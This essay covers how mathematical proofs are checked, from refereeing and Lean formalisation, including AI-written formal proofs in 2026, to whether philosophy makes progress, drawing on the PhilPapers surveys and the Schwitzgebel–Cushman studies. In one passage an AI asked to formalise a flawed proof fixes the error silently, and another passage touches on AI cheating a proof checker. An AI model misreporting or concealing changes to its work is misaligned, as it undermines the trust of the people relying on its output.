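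Journals send proofs to referees before publishing them. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 350 years. While checking the manuscript, the referee Nick Katz kept asking about one step, and Wiles discovered that he could not justify it. He needed the help of his former student Richard Taylor to complete a valid proof, which appeared in 1995 (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). Several experts spent months reading Wiles's manuscript line by line, but an ordinary paper doesn't get such careful refereeing.

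After publication, other mathematicians use the result in their own work. If it is false, somebody may eventually derive a contradiction from it. But people can use a theorem for years without reading its proof, as Vladimir Voevodsky found out. In the early 1990s he wrote a paper that became part of the basis for his theory of motives, in algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations). Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 and built on it. When Voevodsky lectured on it in Princeton in 1999 and 2000, Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step, and Voevodsky noticed only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. The lemma as stated could not be saved, but he replaced it with a weaker and more complicated one, so the theory survived.

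Voevodsky later wrote that the episode had scared him. He concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like other arguments they know to be correct.

A second proof by a different method gives better protection against error, because the same mistake is unlikely to occur in both. For example, two counts of curves on the quintic threefold disagreed, which exposed a faulty computer program within months. Most theorems never get a second proof, though. Mathematicians earn much less credit for proving something again.

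### When a counterexample was not enough

A single counterexample makes a general statement false and should settle the argument at once, but another of Voevodsky's papers shows how long this can take in practice.

Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published what they thought was a proof that a certain kind of algebraic structure can describe every space, up to continuous deformation. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that their main theorem could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

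Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say which step of the original proof was wrong, so the mistake could equally have been in the counterexample. Both of the proof's authors also had strong reputations by then. (Voevodsky won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002.) Other researchers became doubtful and stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged its authors in public.

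So specialists protected themselves fairly well, and the false theorem did little damage to later work. But it stayed in the literature, and readers outside their small circle had no way to know that the specialists had quietly abandoned it. Voevodsky spent much of the rest of his career on proof assistants because he no longer trusted the older methods, including his own judgement.

Sometimes a counterexample shows that mathematicians hadn't settled what their words meant. The philosopher Imre Lakatos explored this in *Proofs and Refutations*, a classroom dialogue first published as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964. The dialogue is about Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

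The teacher presents Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof from the early nineteenth century. Cauchy removes one face of the polyhedron, stretches the rest flat on a table, cuts the flat faces into triangles, and takes the triangles away one at a time while keeping track of the number of corners minus edges plus faces. The students produce exceptions to the rule that this number is 2 for the whole polyhedron. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole hidden inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A square picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

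The class could reject the theorem or protect it by declaring that these solids are not "real" polyhedra, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. He prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. The proof had tacitly assumed that any polyhedron with one face removed can be stretched flat on a table, but a picture frame can't be. Once this assumption becomes an explicit condition, the theorem is true for every solid that meets it. Mathematicians also learn something about shapes with holes, which they had not been thinking about at the start.

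On Lakatos's account, mathematicians often get their final definition of a concept such as the polyhedron from a proof and its counterexamples, after years of using a rougher one. This works well for polyhedra because anyone can draw a picture frame and count its corners. In subjects where examples are hard to find, a bad definition could last much longer.

### Speculation with a label on it

Jaffe and Quinn worried about a different problem. By the early 1990s string theorists were producing striking mathematical claims without proofs. Experimenters could not help them, so they turned to mathematicians, who could tell them whether the claims were right. Jaffe and Quinn call these mathematicians a new "experimental community". Some senior mathematicians liked the results so much that they were encouraging colleagues to work in the same way.

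Jaffe and Quinn argue that low standards of proof have harmed mathematics before. They think a low standard can ruin a whole area, whereas a simple mistake does limited harm. In 1910 Max Dehn published a proof of a basic lemma about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces. Someone found an error in it, and for much of the next 47 years mathematicians treated the lemma as an open problem, until Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved it in 1957. In Jaffe and Quinn's view, Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper *Analysis Situs*, which founded much of topology, did more harm. They say it claimed too much and proved too little, and they blame it for the fifteen or twenty years that passed before the subject began to develop in earnest.

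A serious case is the Italian school of algebraic geometry. From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others classified algebraic surfaces, relying heavily on geometric intuition. Much of their work was right, but as the school's standards of proof slipped, even specialists could no longer tell which results they could use. In 1921 Severi published a proof about families of curves with a gap in it, and the result was not properly proved until Joe Harris did so in 1986. In the 1940s Severi also claimed that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. In 1996 Wolf Barth found one with 65.

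Jaffe and Quinn write that the Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others had to rebuild the subject on new foundations. In 1946 its reputation was still so bad that Weil felt he had to defend his interest in it.

Jaffe and Quinn wanted all speculative work to be labeled rather than banned. They pointed out that conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis had inspired whole fields and did no harm, because everyone knew they were conjectures. They proposed that papers without full proofs should use "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", and should warn readers in the title or abstract. They also wanted most of the credit to go to whoever eventually supplied the proof, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to do that work.

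Michael Atiyah, who had done much to bring string theorists and mathematicians together, replied to Jaffe and Quinn that he agreed with many of the details but thought so much caution would make mathematics stagnate. *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* also includes a complaint that they wanted to charge a toll on one of the few well-built bridges, and an objection that the subject they wanted to create already existed as applied mathematics.

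### Proof or shared understanding

The best-known reply came from William Thurston, a topologist whom Jaffe and Quinn had criticised by name. Thurston had conjectured that every three-dimensional space of a certain kind can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, and had announced a proof for a large class of cases. Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had never published the proof in full. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's reply often forget that he was defending the integrity of his own work.

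In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) rejected the idea that mathematicians can be placed on a single scale from speculation to rigour. He said that mathematicians try to help people understand mathematics, and that proofs are only part of how they do it. He accepted that mathematics is very reliable, but credited this mainly to careful, critical thinking by people who know a subject well, rather than to the checking of formal arguments. Such people would notice if a new claim didn't fit with everything else they understand.

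He supported this with his own history. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual style. Other people then left the field, partly because they expected him to finish it soon and partly because they could not understand the ideas behind his papers. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent his time explaining his way of thinking instead. A community grew up that could use his ideas and eventually wrote out the proofs he had not published. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes his later remark that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians". Grigori Perelman proved the whole conjecture in 2002 and 2003.

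Thurston and his critics could both cite Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thurston observed that experts quickly believed the proof because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The experts were right that the approach would work, but the proof they had accepted contained a gap that took more than a year to repair. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay but thought it steered away from "truth in advertising". They suggested that his account might fit other sciences better than mathematics, since those sciences have weaker tools for making results reliable.

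Thurston seems right about how mathematicians come to believe things, but mathematicians who share an understanding can also share its errors. Severi and his colleagues had trained together and had the same mental pictures, and their agreement did not show which of those pictures were misleading. Voevodsky's readers understood his subject well but missed his mistake for years. In both cases, somebody eventually corrected the errors by insisting on the details.

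### A proof that experts cannot agree about

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The number r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is bigger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is only 30. The conjecture is that big exceptions are rare: for any number k greater than 1, only finitely many cases have c larger than rᵏ.

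In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in total, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. He used a theory with its own vocabulary that he had developed largely alone over many years, and for several years hardly anyone outside his circle could say whether the proof worked.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, experts in related areas, spent five days in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that the argument fails at the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, and that no small change could fix it. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory by treating objects as identical when the proof needs to keep them distinct. A journal published by his own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor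 but took no part in the decision. A small group of mathematicians accepts the proof, but most other number theorists do not.

This is close to the worst case for every method of checking described so far. Referees approved the papers, but that didn't convince other experts. Those experts named the step they thought was wrong, but they didn't convince the author. Nobody can produce a counterexample, because the conjecture itself may well be true. Hardly anyone builds on the result, so it can't fail in use. And instead of the one community Thurston described, there are two, each of which thinks the other has failed to understand something basic.

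In 2025 Mochizuki proposed resolving the dispute by formalising his theory in the proof assistant Lean. The abc conjecture takes only a few lines to state, so if Lean accepted a complete proof of it, Scholze and Stix would have no objection left. A failed attempt would settle less, because Mochizuki could say that the people writing the code had misunderstood him too.

### What a proof assistant checks

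*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one with no gaps, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could write and check one by hand, but it has so many steps that in practice people use a computer.

The polynomial from earlier shows how this works in Lean:

1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean's language: for every real number x, if x ≥ −1 then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0. The meanings of "real number", "≥" and the rest come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.
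2. They write the proof as a series of instructions. Rewrite the expression as (x + 1)(x − 1)², note that the first factor is not negative, note that squares are never negative, and multiply.
3. Lean expands each instruction into smaller steps. Even the rewriting relies on many small laws of algebra, all of which Mathlib has already proved from the axioms.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that every one of those steps follows the rules. If the author had written (x − 1)(x + 1)² by mistake, the rewriting would fail, because the two expressions are not equal, and Lean would report an error at that line.

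The kernel checks a proof the same way whatever the author's reputation and however familiar the argument looks, which is what Voevodsky wanted. How the author found the proof makes no difference either. Authors can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", but Lean records this, so anyone can check that no such gaps remain.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales responded by organising a project to formalise the proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. It took about 20 person-years of work and 500,000 lines of code.

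Scholze, the critic of Mochizuki's proof, turned to Lean to settle a doubt about his own work. In December 2020 he publicly asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid vector spaces", part of a plan to rebuild a large area of analysis. He thought it might be his most important theorem, but the proof had nearly driven him mad and he suspected nobody else had gone through the details. Johan Commelin and a group of volunteers took this on in what became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Within six months they had formalised the part that worried Scholze most, and in July 2022 they finished the rest, confirming that the theorem was correct. They also simplified the proof, and Scholze said he now understood better why it worked. So formalising a proof can produce some of the understanding that Thurston cared about, at least when people do the formalising.

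AI has made writing formal proofs much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, 26 times as many as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros of this function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ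 from its expected value.

People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Mathematicians usually need months or years to judge a serious attempt, but they judged one attempt in a day. Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had proposed checking whether the formal statement matches the one people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it might be exploiting a bug in Lean.

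The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's 17 million lines is identical to Mathlib's statement. Volunteers exported the raw proof in a form that could not run hidden code, and several different checkers then went through it.

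They needed several checkers because the kernel is itself software. AI systems became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and they found some in Lean's kernel, including flaws that could in principle have let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, which was to ship Lean with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that everything it accepts is consistent with ordinary set theory. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who then produced a version in another programming language to guard against compiler faults.

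This is slightly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs that different people wrote in different languages. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI try to cheat this way unless asked to.

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody can learn why it is true by reading them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof meets Jaffe and Quinn's standard about as fully as possible. Thurston would presumably have said that most of the work is still to come, and the Lean community, which looks forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas, seems to agree.

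### Looking for errors in old papers

Mathematicians can also use proof assistants to recheck results that referees accepted long ago. In late 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalising some background for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when they found a faulty argument in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby. A large modern theory depended on the result. No expert seriously thought the theory would fall, and experts soon found a sound argument elsewhere in the literature.

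In 2026, Joseph Tooby-Smith formalised a widely cited physics paper from 2006 and found an error that invalidates its main theorem. The paper gave conditions under which a theory with two Higgs fields, where the Standard Model has one, would be stable.

Companies are now trying to do this on a large scale. Scientific American reports that Math, Inc.'s formalisation systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released its Gemini 4 model's Lean translations of about 28,000 papers, nearly all of them recent. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) counts 1,109 papers for which the AI recorded that it had refuted a key result.

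In one of these papers, on Bayesian learning, several theorems relied on the assumption that a certain measure of error always reaches its minimum. Gemini constructed a case where the measure keeps falling towards zero but never gets there. It added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems, which is almost exactly what Lakatos's students do with the picture frame.

The 1,109 papers may contain errors, but nobody knows yet how many do. Google's records show that AI agents reviewed the translations and that nobody had contacted the papers' authors. According to the notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals. If Gemini mistranslated a theorem and then found a counterexample to its own version, Lean would accept the counterexample even if the original theorem were correct.

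### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Buzzard uses a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily this can happen. The claim is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement to try to prove.

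Someone who reads Lean will usually spot a mistake like that. It is harder to notice when a formal proof covers less than people assume. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, fewer than half came with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Buzzard reports in a post on Xena that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

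A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct, either. Bastounis and colleagues gave an AI the bad proof about the polynomial and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The AI repaired the factorisation without saying so and returned a correct proof. They then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the code proves a weaker bound that needs five. They don't say the paper is wrong, only that Lean has confirmed the theorem but not the written argument, so referees still have to read it.

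They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. This result concerns the worst possible texts, and is little guide to how often a good translator will go wrong on ordinary papers. The practical evidence is mixed. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that formalised 20 research papers on optimisation, and its developers corrected the results by hand before releasing them. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wanted 50 statements that people could trust, so they wrote every one by hand, had people review them, and only then used AI to look for mistakes.

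An author who knows what a theorem is supposed to say may need fairly little effort to check its formalisation. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to confirm that an AI had formalised his own papers correctly. More than a dozen of his colleagues have now verified the formalisations of their own papers. Checking is much harder when the definitions are long and nobody in particular is responsible for them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that a badly organised rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

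The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is an extreme case. Axiom, a company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification. Around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine the theorem's meaning, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the list had left out a group, the theorem would have been false and no proof would exist.

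That is a good argument, but it works in only one direction. If a definition is too broad, so that the list includes things that don't belong, the theorem becomes easier to prove and Lean will still accept it. Only someone who already knows what the list should contain can find that mistake. Many people know this for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have worked with the same function since 1859. The same question arises for a theorem about AI debate that Irving (2023) formalised in Lean. The kernel can check every step of the proof, but a person has to judge whether the "debate" in its definitions is anything like an argument between two real AIs.

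## Whether philosophy makes progress by argument alone

A typical philosophical question is whether a definition captures what it is meant to describe. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what knowledge is, what makes an action wrong and how the mind is related to the body. They have no experiment that could settle these questions, and no proof assistant can check whether a premise is true.

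In a 2020 survey, 42% of philosophers said that philosophy makes a lot of progress, 47% said a little and only 4% said none. But they may not all have meant the same thing by "progress".

### What would count as progress

Philosophers could make several kinds of progress on the old question of whether people can have free will if earlier events determine everything they do. Most obviously, they could agree on the true answer. They could also find better arguments for each answer, distinguish meanings of "free" that earlier writers had treated as one, or refute a few positions without establishing any of the others. Or they could realise that part of the question is about how people make decisions, and hand that part over to psychologists.

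A field could do all of this well except reach agreement. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine imagines philosophers developing ever better versions of moral realism and the error theory without ever being able to choose between them. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral facts, while the error theory holds that all moral claims are false. Improving both theories does seem to be progress of a kind, but it would disappoint anyone who took up philosophy to find out whether there are moral facts.

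### Agreement in philosophy and in the sciences

The philosopher David Chalmers accepts that there are many kinds of progress. But analytic philosophers mostly argue that their claims are true, so he thinks it is fair to ask how often they get to the truth. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he argues that they have not converged on the truth about their big questions as much as scientists have.

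The big questions of a field are whatever its members would list as its big questions at the time. Chalmers looks only at questions that were big at the start of a period, because people rarely call a question big once they agree on the answer. His benchmark is mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. The argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers have not come to agree on their big questions to the extent that mathematicians and natural scientists have.
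2. If philosophers have not come to agree to that extent, they have not converged on the truth to that extent either.

The second premise could be false, though it looks trivial. If scientists had mostly come to agree on falsehoods while philosophers were slowly agreeing on truths, philosophers would have made more progress. Chalmers considers this unlikely, since agreement among scientists is at least as likely as agreement among philosophers to be agreement on the truth.

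Testing the first premise properly would require surveys of philosophers and scientists from 1809 and 1909. Chalmers instead compares two famous lists of problems. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not universally agreed on an answer to any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

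This comparison is a little unfair to Russell, because Hilbert was choosing problems for working mathematicians to solve, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already lasted for centuries. But it would be hard to make a list of 23 big philosophical questions from 1900 where philosophers now agree on the answers to ten.

### What the surveys found

Chalmers also had better evidence about the present. In 2009 he and David Bourget asked the members of 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in the English-speaking world, to choose between answers to 30 questions. About 47% of them replied, which gave 931 responses. (Larger totals for the same survey also circulate, because PhilPapers, the database that ran it, let students and other people take part, and 3,226 did.)

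In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers asked a much broader group of philosophers 100 questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and 1,785 (23% of those invited) completed it. To measure change, they compared the 2009 answers with the 2020 answers of 648 philosophers from a similar set of departments. The table gives the percentage in each year who accepted or leaned towards an answer.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
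|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Is there a god? | No | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes, and we have it | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | Yes | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Duties | 25.9 | 22.5 |
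| | Consequences | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| | Virtues of character | 18.2 | 18.2 |

In 2009, only one of the 30 questions had an answer that more than 80% of philosophers favoured, which was that the external world exists. On 23 questions, fewer than 60% favoured the leading answer.

With samples of this size, a change of less than about five percentage points could easily be chance, so the table is compatible with no real change in opinion. If the rise in support for free will is real and continues at the same rate, support would take about another 80 years to reach 90%.

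Bourget and Chalmers also calculated how much support for each answer had changed relative to the alternatives. The largest shift was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standard for saying someone "knows" something is the same in every context. Among people who answered both surveys, most shifts were under two points.

The surveys have limits. Most respondents were analytic philosophers working in English. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers concede that the answer options often overlapped or left out some views, so some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire. This might have affected the question about the basis of ethics, where many people chose "other" or wanted to combine answers, but it can hardly explain the disagreement about whether the mind is physical.

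### Why arguments seldom settle things

Chalmers calls an argument decisive if the whole community regards its premises and steps as undeniable, or at least very hard to deny. Mathematicians can start such arguments from axioms, and scientists from well-replicated observations. When a philosopher argues for a bold conclusion, opponents can nearly always find a premise to reject without much embarrassment, and they reject it.

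Chalmers thinks that arguments usually remove the crude version of a view and leave a more sophisticated version that is harder to refute. Utilitarianism is an example. Its simplest form is the view that the right action is always the one that produces the most happiness. This seems to imply that a surgeon should kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, and the simplest form of the theory has few defenders left. Many utilitarians now say that people should normally live by firm rules against killing, because living by such rules produces the most happiness in the long run.

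He considers seven deeper explanations for the lack of agreement. Once people find a good method for answering a question, they may start a new science and stop calling the question philosophy. Some questions may have no objective answer. Some disputes may be verbal, with each side using the same word in a different sense. Philosophical claims may lie further from any data than scientific ones do. The profession may reward people for disagreeing. Human minds may have a flaw that gets in the way of answering these questions. Evolution may never have favoured people who were good at them.

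Chalmers suspects that all seven explanations are partly right but together still incomplete. Several also apply to the sciences, since physicists have careers to protect too and our ancestors did not need abstract mathematics to survive. He thinks we still need an account of what makes philosophical questions so different that people like us fail to agree about them, and he admits that he doesn't have one.

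### The best case for optimism

People who think philosophy does settle questions usually begin with Edmund Gettier. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if they believe it, it is true and they have good reason to believe it. In 1963 Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he is right by luck, so he doesn't know it.

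Even Peter van Inwagen, who thinks philosophers agree about almost nothing, lists the failure of the old definition as one of the rare exceptions. This agreement looks less secure in the 2020 survey, where 24% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a question about how to analyse knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Some of them may use "justified" in a stricter sense that excludes Smith's belief, which would repair the definition rather than defend the version Gettier attacked, but the survey can't show how many do. Another 32% preferred a different analysis and 31% thought knowledge has no analysis, so philosophers agree much less about what should replace the definition than about what is wrong with it.

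Stoljar (2017), in *Philosophical progress*, argues that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their big problems and can expect to solve more, much as historians and scientists can. In his view, people miss this because they confuse a topic with the questions that belong to it. Mind and body has been a topic since antiquity, but the questions about it have changed. In the seventeenth century, many philosophers thought that matter moves only when other matter pushes it, and wondered how a soul without a surface could push anything. Physicists gave up that picture of matter long ago, and philosophers now ask whether the facts about conscious experience follow from the physical facts.

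A reply to Stoljar, *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that he deliberately avoids historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind have remained essentially the same since the seventeenth century. The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed way to decide when two questions are the same. Conclusions can range from progress everywhere, if every reformulation counts as a new question, to no progress at all, if only topics are compared.

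### The case that nothing has changed

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall equally fast in a vacuum, and that someone has tried this on the moon. He eventually faints, and he faints again in biology. In a metaphysics class, he understands the professor and raises his hand to point out some mistakes.

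Dietrich supports the story by comparing what physicists and philosophers read. Physicists learn relativity from modern textbooks and don't need to read Einstein's 1905 papers, because they accept the theory and have found clearer ways to present it. Philosophers still study Mill and Wittgenstein in the original, and argue about what they meant, because they have no agreed results to take from these works.

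He expects the objection that philosophers now know slavery is wrong. He answers that political leaders and activists changed people's minds and that philosophers had to catch up. Philosophers agree that slavery is wrong but still disagree about why, which is the part they were supposed to explain.

Dietrich also concedes that individual scientists are often just as stubborn as philosophers. Einstein never accepted quantum mechanics as a complete theory. Science makes progress because the next generation adopts the better theory. So one would expect people in any field to change their views as little as those who answered both PhilPapers surveys did. The small changes in whole departments are better evidence for Dietrich's view, because the departments had hired new people between the surveys, although the eleven years between them is less than a generation.

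Dietrich's case against progress in philosophy is weakest on logic. Aristotle would be lost in a modern logic class. His system can't show that if all horses are animals, then all heads of horses are heads of animals, which any student can now prove in a few lines. Dietrich mentions modern logic but refuses to count it because it has not produced a true philosophical theory that everyone accepts. If only universally accepted theories count as progress, he is nearly right by definition. But refuting an argument or developing a better tool is also an improvement, and philosophers have done both many times.

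### Whether disagreement rules out knowledge

Van Inwagen's comments suggest that if enough experts disagree about a question, none of them knows the answer, even if one of them has a good argument for it. Chalmers doubts this, because he thinks he would still know that he was conscious no matter how many of his colleagues denied that consciousness exists. But he accepts that a community can't be said to know something that its experts dispute.

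Most philosophers also seem to think that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. In 2020, 70% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards this view. If they are right, a dispute doesn't prove that anyone has been careless, but it also follows that a philosopher can reason well and still be wrong.

Even if one of the experts knows the answer, someone outside the field still has to work out which one. Deferring to specialists doesn't always help. Among philosophers who took a side in 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in a god, compared with 17% of the other philosophers. The specialists may understand the arguments better, or religious people may be more likely to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

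Philosophy may also look less successful than it is because questions leave the field once they are solved. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of it. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, complained that philosophers ask good questions but have no techniques for answering them, and that scientists always solve the problems in the end. A philosopher could reply that if people stop calling a problem philosophy once it is solved, philosophy will have only unsolved problems left, however well philosophers do.

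A fair test would start with a list of questions from a particular date and follow them even if they moved into other fields. Chalmers suggests starting in 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. He thinks the sciences that split off later settled too few of the old questions to change the result. Psychologists have not worked out how the mind is related to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. This is only his estimate, but it seems reasonable. Even if philosophy deserved credit for everything physicists and psychologists have discovered, that would not show that people can make this kind of progress by argument alone, because most of those discoveries came from experiments.

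### Whether trained intuition is reliable

Gettier's argument works only if readers agree that Smith doesn't know who will get the job. Much of philosophy depends on such intuitive judgements about imaginary cases. If experts judge these cases well, their judgements give philosophers something like data.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by varying the order in which people read the cases. The order has no bearing on whether an action is wrong, so it shouldn't affect an expert's judgement. Their 2012 paper, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that it affected philosophers about as much as other people. They then tried to eliminate the effect in a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise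 and Reflection* (2015).

All participants read the Switch case of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. They also read either the Push case, in which someone can stop the boxcar only by pushing a hiker in front of it, or the Drop case, which replaces the push with a lever and a trapdoor. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The experimenters told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

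Across all participants, 24% of those who read Switch first gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. So reading the two cases in the other order would have changed at least a fifth of the participants' verdicts on whether the cases are morally equivalent.

Philosophers did no better than the comparison group. Those who were told to reflect took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Neither familiarity with the trolley problem nor a settled opinion about it made a detectable difference. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same in one order and 56% in the other. This gap was larger than for other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

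A second test examined whether wording changed people's choices. Participants imagined that an unusual disease would kill 800 people unless someone acted, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise would save nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the description said how many people would "be saved", and 79% chose it when the same numbers were given in terms of how many would "die". The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%.

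The wording made less difference to people's answers when they had just read a similar case with the opposite wording. This is evidence against one explanation that would make the different answers reasonable, which is that people might take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 will die" to mean at least 600. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that, if they did, the same difference should appear whenever people read those words.

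The evidence that order affects philosophers' views on general principles is weaker. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. In 2012 the order of the cases seemed to change how many philosophers accepted it, with 62% accepting it in one order and 46% in the other. In the later experiment the shares were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference.

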